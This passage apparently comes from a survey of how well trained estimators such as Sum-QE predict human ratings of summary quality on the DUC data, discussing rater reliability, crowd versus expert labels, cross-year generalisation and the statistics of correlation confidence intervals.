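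Averaging causes the whole gap. The estimator's errors for system A are 0, −2 and +2, which add up to zero, as do its errors for the other systems. With real data the errors cancel only partly, but they cancel more as the number of topics grows. If errors are independent and typically about 1 point, the error of an average over 45 topics is about 1/√45, or 0.15 points. Averaging does not remove an error that affects all of a system's summaries, such as a bonus for long sentences.

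Pitler and colleagues reported higher accuracy for comparisons between systems than for comparisons between individual summaries. Their continuity features ordered 91.4% of system pairs correctly for structure and coherence in 2007, compared with 70.4% of summary pairs. The difference was larger for features based on which words tend to occur in neighbouring sentences. For referential clarity, these features ordered 87.8% of system pairs correctly but only 53.3% of summary pairs, hardly better than guessing.

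The choice of level also affects which estimator looks best. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranked 32 automatic metrics using 12 correlation measures, which combined four ways of grouping scores with r, ρ and τ. On a widely used set of news summaries, no two measures produced the same ranking, and rankings differed most between measures that grouped scores differently. Pearson's r over all pooled outputs gave the most stable rankings and separated metrics best, while system-level measures separated them worst. Stability alone does not justify pooling, however, because a pooled correlation also rises when an estimator recognises difficult topics, which does not help anyone choose between two summaries of the same articles.

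Xenouleas and colleagues reported only system-level correlations for Sum-QE, which are the right evidence for comparing systems during development. But they also proposed using Sum-QE to tell users how good a summary is and to select the best of several systems' outputs. Both uses depend on summary-level agreement, which the paper does not report.

The paper's supplement does contain one scored summary from 2007, about the Library of Congress:

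| Question | Assessor | Sum-QE | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 5 | 4.72 | 4.48 |
| Non-redundancy | 4 | 4.12 | 5.20 |
| Referential clarity | 4 | 2.48 | 3.52 |
| Focus | 4 | 3.76 | 3.08 |
| Structure and coherence | 4 | 2.64 | 1.08 |

Xenouleas and colleagues point out that Sum-QE came closer to the assessor's ratings than the recurrent network did on every question but one, and that three of its scores were very close. The other two were too low by 1.52 and 1.36 points on a scale that spans only 4 points. Its score for structure was near that year's average rating of 2.42, so it largely did not reflect the assessor's judgement that this summary was unusually well organised.

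The example shows that errors of this size occur, and the 5.20 shows that a linear output layer can produce scores outside the rating scale. One summary is not enough to estimate how common such errors are or to calculate a correlation. It is also unclear whether the estimator or the assessor was right. The summary contains the phrase "This letter and hundreds of others", but no earlier sentence mentions a letter, so a low score for referential clarity is defensible, and another assessor might have given one.

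### How rater disagreement limits agreement

A rating reflects both the text and the rater's mood, habits and attention. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the texts. If the rest is random noise, even a perfect estimator cannot be expected to correlate with the ratings at more than √R.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies this formula to tests of spoken English. It reports a reliability of 0.371 for one trained rater's fluency scores and 0.979 for the consensus of 80 raters. By the formula, a perfect model could reach about 0.99 against the consensus but only 0.61 against a single rater.

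DUC's linguistic ratings come from single assessors, so the lower kind of limit applies to summary-level agreement. Its size is unknown because NIST's double rating in 2005 covered only content. For content, the two assessors' averages had a correlation of 0.82, which puts an estimator's system-level limit at √0.82, or about 0.91, if both assessors were equally reliable. An estimator that has learned an assessor's personal habits could exceed such a limit without judging quality any better.

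Even a single expert can score identical summaries differently. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, found 226 pairs of identical summaries among the 4,576 that NIST's assessors had rated in 2009. On a ten-point scale for linguistic quality, the same assessor gave both copies the same score in 117 pairs (52%), scores one point apart in 82, and scores two or three points apart in 27. No estimator that reads only the text could match both scores when they differ.

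Researchers often use a more modest standard, the agreement of one rater with the group. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024) estimates it by repeatedly sampling individual ratings and correlating them with everyone's combined ratings. It calls the result an upper bound but warns that models may exceed it. Models can exceed it because a single rater's score contains that person's noise, while a model trained on many people's ratings may predict their average more accurately than any one of them. A model that passes this mark is at least as useful as one more rater but may still have room to improve.

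Haldar and colleagues made the comparison stricter by leaving each expert out of the group in turn. For coherence, the α between one expert and the median of the other two averaged 0.60. The regression they trained on Gemma 3's internal vectors reached 0.68 against the median of all three experts. The median of three is less noisy than the median of two, so the difference overstates the regression's advantage.

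### Expert and crowd ratings

Experts are expensive, so many researchers have hired crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments. Gillick and Liu tested whether crowd workers could replace experts in rating summaries. They selected eight systems from NIST's 2009 campaign, covering the full range of quality, and had two workers rate each system's summary for each of 44 topics. The workers saw two reference summaries instead of the source articles. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the submitted work, typically because workers finished too quickly and gave uniform scores. The evaluation cost $55.

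The remaining ratings were still noisy. Two workers rating the overall quality of the same summary differed by 2.4 points out of 10 on average. Differences between raters explained 44% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with 28% for the experts. Differences between systems explained only 5% of the variation for the crowd, compared with 13% for the experts.

The crowd and the experts disagreed most clearly about the baseline that copied the opening of the most recent article. Both groups ranked it first for linguistic quality, but the crowd also ranked it first for overall quality, where the experts ranked it sixth. Gillick and Liu concluded that non-experts confuse readability with content. The published averages also support a narrower reading, that the crowd mainly misjudged this one system, which read well but had little content. Among the other seven systems, the crowd's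 averages for overall quality ordered 20 of 21 pairs as the experts did, although few of those differences were statistically significant in the crowd's ratings.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) made a larger comparison with newer systems in *SummEval*. They collected 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems and 100 articles, which Haldar and colleagues later used. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. All three experts had written about summarization for academic conferences or in a thesis.

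At first, the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly better than the experts did (α = 0.49 versus 0.41). The experts then reconsidered their largest disagreements, and their α rose to 0.71. They could see one another's scores when they did this, so 0.71 overstates how well three independent experts would agree. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to 0.

Haldar and colleagues broke this down by quality, again using α:

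| Quality | One expert against the other two | Crowd against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The crowd's most common rating was 4 for every quality, whereas the experts gave mostly 5s for consistency and fluency. Some of the negative values therefore reflect a difference in how high the two groups tended to rate. But one summary that Fabbri and colleagues describe shows that the groups also understood the qualities differently. It repeated words ("camera camera camera") but contained no false statements. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

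Experts who agree may share a mistaken view, but testing raters on known errors avoids this problem. *LongEval* (2023) describes a qualification task in which people had to detect errors that researchers had inserted into summaries. Crowd workers with good records were right 62% of the time, while guessing would give about 50% if the two answers were equally common. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The freelancers were not summarization researchers, so careful reading may be enough to detect such errors.

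Newer evidence from outside summarization supports the same conclusion. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers and language models with the human coders of 14 text classification studies. The average α with those coders was 0.20 for the crowd workers and 0.33 for the models, and the models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. For translation, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites findings that agreement between linguists and crowd workers can be extremely low.

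A simpler task can make crowd ratings more useful. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) used the DUC summaries of 2005 and 2006 and had workers judge individual facts, as in the Pyramid method, instead of rating whole summaries. Each fact still needed several answers, since using three workers instead of five lowered the correlation with expert scores by about 0.06 for 2005 and 0.08 for 2006. This approach suits content, but structure and coherence are hard to divide into small factual questions.

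Expert ratings are thus the better training labels on present evidence, but they reflect a particular standard. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) argues that the errors developers look for may not be the ones that bother real users, and that people who write and read summaries should help design the guidelines. An estimator could agree perfectly with summarization researchers and still poorly predict what a newspaper's readers find clear.

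### Agreement on one question can come from another

High agreement with the ratings for one quality does not prove that an estimator measures that quality, because ratings for different qualities can be strongly correlated. Across the 35 systems of 2006, Pitler and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the average ratings for referential clarity and focus. The correlation was 0.80 between focus and structure, and 0.76 between referential clarity and structure.

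A model that exactly reproduced the 2006 ranking for referential clarity, with no other information about focus, would still have a rank correlation of 0.89 with the focus ratings. Sum-QE's best result for focus that year was 0.88, so we can't tell from the correlation whether Sum-QE learned about focus itself or only about referential clarity.

Pitler and colleagues found this problem in their own results. Features that track how people and things recur from sentence to sentence should be weak predictors of grammaticality, yet they ordered 90.2% of system pairs correctly for it, compared with 91.7% for features designed for grammar. Pitler and colleagues attribute this to the correlation of 0.54 between the systems' ratings for grammaticality and structure. The gap was wider for individual summaries, at 61.3% against 69.4%, so summary-level results better showed which features concerned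 grammar.

The qualities may be correlated because one fault damages several of them. A sentence copied without its context, for example, can harm both referential clarity and structure. A rater's general impression may also affect every answer, and in DUC the same assessor answered all five questions. *SummEval* shows how much these correlations can vary between groups of raters. Haldar and colleagues calculated α between each pair of its four qualities. For the crowd workers, all six values were between 0.36 and 0.57, as if the workers had rated a single quality. For the experts, α was 0.52 between coherence and relevance and 0.43 between consistency and fluency, while the other four values were slightly negative.

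A better test would use pairs of summaries in which one is rated higher for focus and the other for referential clarity. An estimator that really measures focus should usually score the more focused summary higher. Neither Pitler and colleagues nor Xenouleas and colleagues report such a test. The test would matter most for systems that write their own sentences, because these systems can produce a summary that has clear pronouns but goes off topic.

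### The objection that ratings are not objective

Vasilyev and colleagues objected that a trained estimator is only as objective as one group's ratings of one set of documents, unless the training texts are a massive, representative sample of all the documents of interest. The DUC collection is clearly not such a sample, since it covers 145 topics from a few news sources.

The objection's point about noise is weaker than its point about bias. A model given only the summary gets no direct information about which of a campaign's ten assessors rated it, so their individual quirks partly cancel out in training. This is why an estimator can predict a group's average better than a single member does. Tastes that all the assessors shared do not cancel out, and neither do peculiarities of the news articles or of extractive systems.

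Estimators trained without ratings still depend on human judgment for validation. Vasilyev and colleagues showed without any ratings that BLANC nearly always scores real summaries above random words or sentences from the same article. But to show that it can also rank plausible summaries, they hired and trained ten annotators and correlated BLANC with their average scores. They described this as independent confirmation, not full validation, because human scoring is fallible. However, a quality such as referential clarity depends on whether readers can tell who "he" is, so it is hard to see what else could validate a score for it.

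The best reply to this objection is therefore to test it. If an estimator has learned only one group's preferences and the peculiarities of the documents that group rated, its agreement with expert ratings should fall when the assessors, topics and systems change.

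## Testing on a year the estimator has not seen

An estimator is useful only if it can score texts that nobody has rated, so its test data should be as new to it as possible. The DUC ratings allow a leave-one-year-out test, in which researchers train an estimator on all years but one and test it on the remaining year. This test is harder than the usual random split but easier than it looks, because much stays the same from year to year.

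### Why a random split flatters an estimator

Suppose a researcher shuffles the 1,750 system summaries of 2006, trains an estimator on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. Each of the 35 systems then has about 40 summaries in the training data and 10 in the test data, and each topic has about 28 in the training data and 7 in the test data. Systems leave recognisable traces in their summaries. For example, one always breaks off mid-sentence, and another leaves in datelines. The estimator can learn that summaries with a certain trace usually get a 2 for structure, and then predict the ratings of that system's test summaries roughly correctly without measuring their structure. It can also learn that summaries about global warming get low ratings, because a strict assessor rated that topic.

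A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Imagine an estimator that recognises which system wrote a summary and knows nothing else, so its score is the system's average rating in the training data. The researcher divides the 50 topics into five groups of ten and tests on each group after training on the other four. Let T be the sum of a system's 50 ratings and Sₖ the sum of its ratings in group k. The estimator then gives each of the system's summaries in group k the score (T − Sₖ)/40, and the average over all five groups is

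(1/5) Σ (T − Sₖ)/40 = (5T − T)/200 = T/50

This is exactly the system's average human rating, so system-level agreement is perfect even though the estimator cannot tell a system's good summaries from its bad ones. The researcher in this example kept all summaries of a topic on the same side of the split, but that did not help because the systems were still on both sides. The estimator would have no basis for scoring a system that was not in the training data.

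A random split cannot show how much an estimator relies on recognizing systems, though real estimators do not work by recognition alone. Simple-QE's ten-fold test has this weakness if its folds were random, and so does the regression on Gemma 3's internal vectors, whose training and test data included the same 16 systems.

### What a new year changes and what it leaves in place

Leaving out a whole year keeps that year's summaries, topics and articles out of the training data, but the same teams can still appear in both the training and test years. Dang lists 31 entries for 2005 besides the baseline, and Dang's overview of the next campaign lists 34. Groups that had entered in 2005 submitted 24 of those 34, counting one system that had moved to another institution. Several systems kept their names, such as Fudan University's FDUSUM, though a name does not show how much of the program stayed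 the same.

The overlap is harder to count for 2007 because NIST's *Workshop Schedule* (2007) lists only the teams that gave talks. The talk titles mention four groups that had entered in 2006: Microsoft Research, Language Computer Corporation, the University of Avignon's LIA and the National University of Singapore. Language Computer Corporation and the National University of Singapore had also entered in 2005.

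The baseline that copied the opening of the most recent article was the only system to take part in all three years in nearly the same form. In 2006 its average score for structure was 4.22, compared with a mean of 2.39 for all 35 systems, and it alone accounted for 36% of the variance in the systems' structure scores. An estimator trained on the baseline's summaries from one year should easily rank the baseline first in another, which raises Pearson's r in particular.

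Conroy and Dang mention that many of the 2007 assessors had also worked on the 2006 summaries, but they give no number. If most assessors were the same in both years, we cannot tell from the 2007 test whether an estimator has learned these people's shared tastes. The agency, the five questions, the word limit and the genre also stayed the same.

More changed between 2005 and 2006 than between 2006 and 2007. According to Dang's slides for the 2006 workshop, NIST took the 2005 topics from its older evaluations of search engines, while the 2006 topics were new. The average topic had 32 articles in 2005 and 25 in 2006. The news sources and the scale for content also changed. In 2007 NIST kept the sources and the number of articles. Training on 2006 and testing on 2007 is therefore the mildest test that the three years offer.

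### A blend of ROUGE scores that did not carry over

Pitler and colleagues tested on a later year because results from one year "might not carry over to the next". Their example was an experiment by Conroy and Dang, who had tried to predict the content rating from a weighted sum of several ROUGE scores. If aᵢⱼ is the average score of system i on ROUGE version j, and bᵢ is the system's average content rating, their method looks for the weights xⱼ that give

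Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

the highest possible correlation with bᵢ. They called the result ROSE.

Within a single year, Conroy and Dang fitted the weights on three quarters of the systems and tested them on the rest, repeating this over 4,000 random splits. Compared with the best single ROUGE version, blending raised the typical correlation only from 0.939 to 0.940 in 2005 and from 0.906 to 0.915 in 2007. In 2006, no blend beat the best single version. The best single version also changed each year, from ROUGE-2 in 2005 to ROUGE-1 in 2006 and ROUGE-3 in 2007.

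They then fitted the weights on one year and applied them to a later one. For this they used only NIST's three official scores: ROUGE-2, ROUGE-SU4 (which also counts word pairs with up to four words between them) and ROUGE-BE (which counts pairs of grammatically linked words). The correlations with content ratings across the automatic systems were:

| Fitted on | Tested on | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 | ROUGE-BE | ROSE |
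|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2006 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2005 | 2007 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2006 | 2007 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

ROSE still agreed well with the assessors in a new year, but its advantage over the metrics it combines did not transfer reliably. In 2006 it did slightly worse than two of them. Testing ROSE only within 2005 would not have revealed this, though its gain there was negligible.

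Conroy and Dang suspected that assessors had changed their criteria for judging content, which is possible, but other things changed too. ROUGE-2 has no weights to learn, yet according to Dang its correlation with the content ratings fell from 0.93 in 2005 to 0.84 in 2006. It then rose to 0.88 in 2007. The type of question may be part of the reason. Within 2005, the correlation was 0.93 on topics where the user wanted specifics and 0.83 on those where the user wanted a general overview. An estimator's correlation can therefore fall in a new year for reasons other than its training.

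Conroy and Dang also added the assessors' ratings for grammaticality and focus to the blend. The resulting blend equalled or beat each individual ROUGE score in all three tests. It is not automatic, because assessors must first rate the new summaries, but the result suggests that an estimator of linguistic quality could help to predict content ratings too. The five linguistic questions also look like a safer training target than content, because NIST never changed their wording or scale.

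### From 2006 to 2007 with hand-made features

Pitler and colleagues developed their features and trained their rankers on only the 2006 summaries, then tested the rankers on the 2007 summaries. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the rankers ordered correctly; guessing would give 50%. "Best class" is the most accurate of the nine feature classes, and "combined" is the meta-ranker that uses all nine.

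| Question | Systems, best class | Systems, combined | Summaries, best class | Summaries, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 91.7 | 92.9 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Non-redundancy | 88.5 | 87.9 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| Referential clarity | 92.9 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| Focus | 89.2 | 87.8 | 65.4 | 67.4 |
| Structure and coherence | 91.4 | 90.0 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

The 32 systems of 2007 form 496 pairs, so an accuracy of 90% means about 50 pairs were in the wrong order. The combined ranker misordered two summaries of the same topic about three times in ten, which was good for its time. Pitler and colleagues point out that at a 2008 workshop on machine translation, all 15 automatic metrics had an accuracy between 42% and 56% on single sentences.

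The combined columns give a fairer estimate of performance on a new year, because the best class is known only after the test and it varied. For non-redundancy, the continuity features were best at ordering systems, but Coh-Metrix, a general set of 54 readability and cohesion measures, was best at ordering summaries. The difference is small here, since the combined ranker was never more than 1.4 points behind the best class.

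Pitler and colleagues showed that their results generalised once, between the two most similar years, with many of the same assessors and at least some of the same teams. Their claim that the design "guarantees" that the results generalise at least from one year to the next is therefore too strong.

### Sum-QE's three folds

Xenouleas and colleagues tested on each of the three years in turn. They trained Sum-QE on 3,190 summaries for the 2005 test, 3,040 for 2006 and 3,350 for 2007. The table shows Spearman's ρ between the systems' average scores and their average human ratings. The first three columns of figures are for the three variants of Sum-QE. The recurrent network also had three variants, and ROUGE had many versions, so the table gives the best of each. The last column is for language models that were not trained on ratings. It uses GPT-2 for grammaticality and, for the last three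 qualities, BERT's estimate of how well each sentence follows the one before.

| Question | Year | Separate models | One regressor | Five regressors | Recurrent network | ROUGE | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 2005 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| | 2006 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| | 2007 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
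| Non-redundancy | 2005 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.12 | – |
| | 2006 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.51 | −0.40 | – |
| | 2007 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 | −0.30 | – |
| Referential clarity | 2005 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| | 2006 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| | 2007 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Focus | 2005 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
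| | 2006 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| | 2007 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Structure and coherence | 2005 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| | 2006 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| | 2007 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Apart from non-redundancy in 2005, Sum-QE agreed well with the assessors in every year, and its best variant always beat the other methods. The recurrent network was less consistent, with a best correlation for grammaticality of 0.62 in one year and 0.19 in another.

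ROUGE did poorly even though Xenouleas and colleagues picked its best version for each year in hindsight. Its correlations for non-redundancy were negative because ROUGE rewards content and does not penalise repetition, and Conroy and Dang found that the systems with better content ratings tended to be more repetitive in 2006 and 2007. Several systems with poor content hardly repeated themselves. Much of the repetition consisted of full noun phrases where a person would have written a pronoun.

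Xenouleas and colleagues did not compare Sum-QE with the ranker that Pitler and colleagues had built nine years earlier. Both teams tested on the 32 systems of 2007, however, and converting Sum-QE's published values of Kendall's τ to pairwise accuracy makes the results comparable:

| Question | Combined ranker, trained on 2006 | Sum-QE's best variant, trained on 2005 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 93% | 84% |
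| Non-redundancy | 88% | 80% |
| Referential clarity | 92% | 90% |
| Focus | 88% | 87% |
| Structure and coherence | 90% | 89% |

The older ranker matched or beat Sum-QE on every question, though it was trained on about half as many summaries. A few tied systems could shift these figures slightly, and with only 32 systems the small gaps are not meaningful. The ranker also had the advantages of being trained directly to order summaries and of using some features that compared the summary with the source articles. Even so, these results do not support the idea that BERT made estimators better at ranking systems from a new year.

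### Why non-redundancy in 2005 was so hard to predict

For non-redundancy in 2005, Sum-QE's ρ was only 0.33 to 0.38. Xenouleas and colleagues attribute this to the ratings, which varied little because nearly all the systems were good at avoiding repetition. The systems' average ratings had a mean of 4.41 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the smallest for any question in any year. Correlation falls when the rated systems barely differ in quality, an effect known as restriction of range.

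If the estimator's score for a system is its human rating plus an independent error, the expected correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the systems' ratings and e is that of the errors. Sum-QE's Pearson correlation for non-redundancy in 2005 was about 0.49. With σ = 0.20, this corresponds to an error of e = 0.36. If the error had stayed the same but the systems had differed as much as they did in 2007, when σ was 0.31, r would have been 0.66. With a spread of 0.50, as for referential clarity in 2005, it would have been 0.81. Sum-QE's actual correlation for non-redundancy in 2007 was 0.69 to 0.80, so the narrow range explains much of the gap between the two years, but probably not all of it.

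Scores can be close to the human ratings even when the correlation is low. Sum-QE's scores for non-redundancy in 2005 were closer to the human ratings than its scores for referential clarity, where ρ was 0.81 to 0.91. A program that gave every system a 4.41 would have had a typical error of only 0.20 points, but it could not have ranked them.

The human ranking that Sum-QE had to reproduce was itself uncertain. NIST tested which systems differed significantly, and Dang's published results show that only 7 of the 496 pairs of systems in 2005 did so on non-redundancy, compared with 122 on referential clarity.

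The opposite effect occurs when a test covers an artificially wide range. Conroy and Dang found that the 2005 ratings for content and structure had a correlation of 0.08 among the automatic systems and 0.31 among the human writers, but 0.91 when they combined the two groups, because people did better than machines on both. Pitler and colleagues made a related criticism of earlier studies of coherence features, which had covered fewer than five automatic summarizers and mixed their output with human summaries. An estimator could do well in such a test just by telling human summaries from automatic ones, so Pitler and colleagues trained and tested their main rankers on automatic systems only.

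The range of the ratings also complicates comparisons between years. Sum-QE's ρ, averaged over the five questions and three variants, was 0.64 in 2005, 0.80 in 2006 and 0.85 in 2007. The systems' ratings varied most in 2007 on all five questions and least in 2005 on all except focus, so at least part of the rise comes from the test data. Range does not explain all of it, since the ratings for focus varied slightly less in 2006 than in 2005, yet Sum-QE predicted them better in 2006. The different newspapers and topics of 2005 may have made that year harder.

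### Design choices that do not carry over

A leave-one-year-out test can still overstate an estimator's performance if researchers choose the estimator's design after seeing the test results. Sum-QE's variant with five regressors had the highest ρ in 7 of the 15 combinations of question and year, the variant with one regressor in 5, and the separate models in 3. Structure was the only question on which the same variant scored highest every year. On focus, the five-regressor variant scored highest in 2005 and 2006, but a developer who chose it for 2007 on that basis would have had the worst of the three, with a ρ of 0.82 instead of 0.89.

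Choosing the wrong variant usually makes little difference. In 2007, the best variant for each question averaged 0.87, while the three fixed designs averaged between 0.84 and 0.85. Someone who uses Sum-QE in a new year should expect the lower range, because no one can know in advance which variant will be best for each question.

Perplexity depends much more on such a choice. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and Xenouleas and colleagues used it to predict grammaticality. Because a few bad words can make a summary ungrammatical, they counted only the k tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability p:

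perplexity = 2^(−(1/k) Σ log₂ p)

With a small k, the score depends on the worst few places in the text, but as k grows, it depends more on how ordinary the wording is overall. In their supplement, Xenouleas and colleagues report that the best k varied significantly from year to year for both GPT-2 and BERT, and conclude that this makes language models impractical for quality estimation. The best k probably varies because it depends on how many faults a typical summary contains and how many of its unlikely words are merely rare names.

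Computing perplexity requires no ratings, but tuning k does, and a k tuned on one year may be wrong for the next. Even with a tuned k, GPT-2's correlation was 0.68 in 2005, 0.39 in 2006 and 0.78 in 2007. In 2005 it ranked the systems about as well as Sum-QE did, so researchers who tested only on that year could have concluded that training on ratings was unnecessary.

Sum-QE also had settings to tune. Xenouleas and colleagues chose them on a held-out part of the training data, so the test year did not affect the choice. If that part was a random sample, though, it shared systems and topics with the rest of the training data. The settings would then have been the best for familiar systems, but possibly not for a new year.

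### How far three adjacent years reach

Developers always apply an estimator to texts newer than its training data. Only one of Sum-QE's three folds matches this, the one that trains on 2005 and 2006 and tests on 2007. The fold that tests on 2005 trains on data from 2006 and 2007, which includes later work by many of the same teams. This is still a fair test of whether an estimator works on other topics and articles, but it is weaker evidence about future texts. Teams revise their systems in response to earlier results, and training data from later years already includes the output of those revised systems.

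The 2007 fold had the best average result of the three, but that year's systems differed the most in quality, which made them the easiest to rank. Pitler and colleagues also tested on the 2007 data, so the evidence that either estimator can predict linguistic quality in a later year comes from one set of 1,440 summaries.

With three years of data, researchers could train on 2005 alone and test on 2006 and 2007 to see whether accuracy falls as the gap grows. Neither team reports this test for linguistic quality. Conroy and Dang did it for content, and ROSE weights fitted on 2005 worked as well on 2007 as weights fitted on 2006 (0.90 and 0.89). ROSE has only three weights to fit, so it could learn little that was specific to one year, and the result may not hold for a network with millions of weights.

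Results from the three years show that these estimators had not simply memorised topics or individual summaries. If NIST had run the same task again in 2008, with the same questions and many of the same teams, a developer could reasonably have used Sum-QE or the older ranker to compare versions of a system. The results cannot show how quickly an estimator goes out of date, because the only large change came between 2005 and 2006, when the newspapers, the source of the topics and the spread of the ratings all changed together, and their effects cannot be separated. Nearly all the systems in all three years also copied their sentences from the articles, so none of these years can be used to test how an estimator would handle systems that write their own.

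Xenouleas and colleagues thought that Sum-QE could be used on other kinds of text without further training, although they expected a small amount of new annotated data to help, especially in fields with specialised vocabulary. They left measuring its accuracy on such texts to future work. Kriz and colleagues adapted Sum-QE to simplified text by training it on new ratings from that task, and the later study of German summaries and translations also used new ratings. These studies show that the design is useful elsewhere, but they do not test whether a model trained on the DUC ratings still works on other texts.

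## Small annotated corpora and few competing systems

The DUC ratings cover too few summaries for training and too few systems for testing. Each version of Sum-QE had 3,040 to 3,350 individual summaries to learn from. A system-level test has one data point per system, so a test on DUC 2005 has only 32. If NIST had rated twice as many topics, Sum-QE would have had more training data and each system's average would have been more precise, but the number of data points in the test would have stayed the same.

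Even the training summaries vary less than their number implies, because summaries from one system tend to share the same faults. The smallest training set combines 2005 and 2007, which together had 95 topics and 64 system entries. A network with over a hundred million weights was therefore trained on 45 or 50 summaries from each entry.

### What 32 systems can show

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation r from n systems is Fisher's transformation. It converts r to a scale on which the sampling error hardly depends on r:

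z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

95% interval for z: z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

With 32 systems and r = 0.90, z is 1.47 and the margin is 0.36, so the ends of the interval for z are 1.11 and 1.84. Converting them back gives an interval for r from 0.80 to 0.95. With the same number of systems, a correlation of 0.33 has an interval from about −0.02 to 0.61, which includes both no agreement and fairly good agreement.

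Sum-QE's lowest rank correlation for non-redundancy in 2005 was 0.33, and the formula for rank correlations gives almost the same interval. Its Pearson correlation on that question was about 0.49, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.72. Sum-QE therefore probably detected some differences in redundancy, but how well it did so is uncertain.

Precision improves slowly as systems are added. Halving the margin requires quadrupling n − 3, which means 119 systems instead of 32. TAC 2008, which was unusually large, had 58. Precision also depends on how a campaign distributes a fixed number of ratings across systems. DUC 2005 and *SummEval* have the same number of rated summaries, but those in *SummEval* come from only 16 systems. A correlation of 0.90 would have an interval from 0.73 to 0.97 on *SummEval*, about one and a half times as wide as on DUC 2005.

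### Resampling systems, inputs or both

Fisher's formula assumes that scores and ratings follow a normal distribution. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found that summarization data generally do not. They used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Their method arranges the scores in a grid with a row for each system and a column for each input. It randomly draws as many rows as the grid has, allowing repeats, does the same with the columns, and computes the correlation on the new grid. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

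Resampling only the inputs treats the systems as fixed, so the interval applies to these systems on new topics, while resampling only the systems gives an interval for new systems on the same topics. A developer usually has new systems and new topics, and so needs to resample both.

To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and inputs in half at random, computed an interval for one metric on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. They did this 1,000 times for each of three collections. The table shows how often it did for system-level Pearson correlations:

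| Collection | Systems | Fisher's formula | Systems resampled | Inputs resampled | Both resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | 58 | 72% | 76% | 58% | 82% |
| *SummEval* | 16 | 87% | 81% | 70% | 98% |
| REALSumm, also news | 25 | 85% | 80% | 68% | 94% |

Resampling only the input texts did worst every time, which suggests that the choice of systems contributes more to the uncertainty than the choice of texts.

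Deutsch and colleagues considered 95% the ideal and recommended resampling both. That target is too high for an interval around the true correlation, because the correlation on the other half also has sampling error. If both halves are equally uncertain, an accurate interval should contain the other half's result only about 83% of the time. By this standard, Fisher's formula worked well on the two news collections but poorly on TAC 2008, where resampling both was about right. The wider intervals are still useful for predicting the result of another test of the same size.

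Resampling both the systems and the inputs can give very wide confidence intervals. For ROUGE-2, the 95% interval for the system-level Kendall's τ was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008 and −0.09 to 0.84 on *SummEval*, so on *SummEval* it could be misordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs. Intervals for summary-level correlations were narrower.

### Comparing two estimators on the same systems

Two estimators can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly. Researchers test both on the same systems against the same human ratings, so an unusual set of ratings tends to lower or raise both correlations together. A paired test takes this into account. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, proposed Williams's test, which was already in use for translation metrics. If r₁ and r₂ are the two estimators' correlations with the ratings,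 and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

t = (r₁ − r₂) √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³)

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁² − r₂² + 2r₁₂r₁r₂

Suppose two estimators correlate with expert ratings at 0.90 and 0.85 across 32 systems. If their scores correlate with each other at 0.97, t is 2.58, above the threshold of 2.05 for significance at the 5% level. If they correlate at only 0.80, t is 1.10 and the difference could easily be chance. The confidence intervals around 0.90 and 0.85 are the same in both cases.

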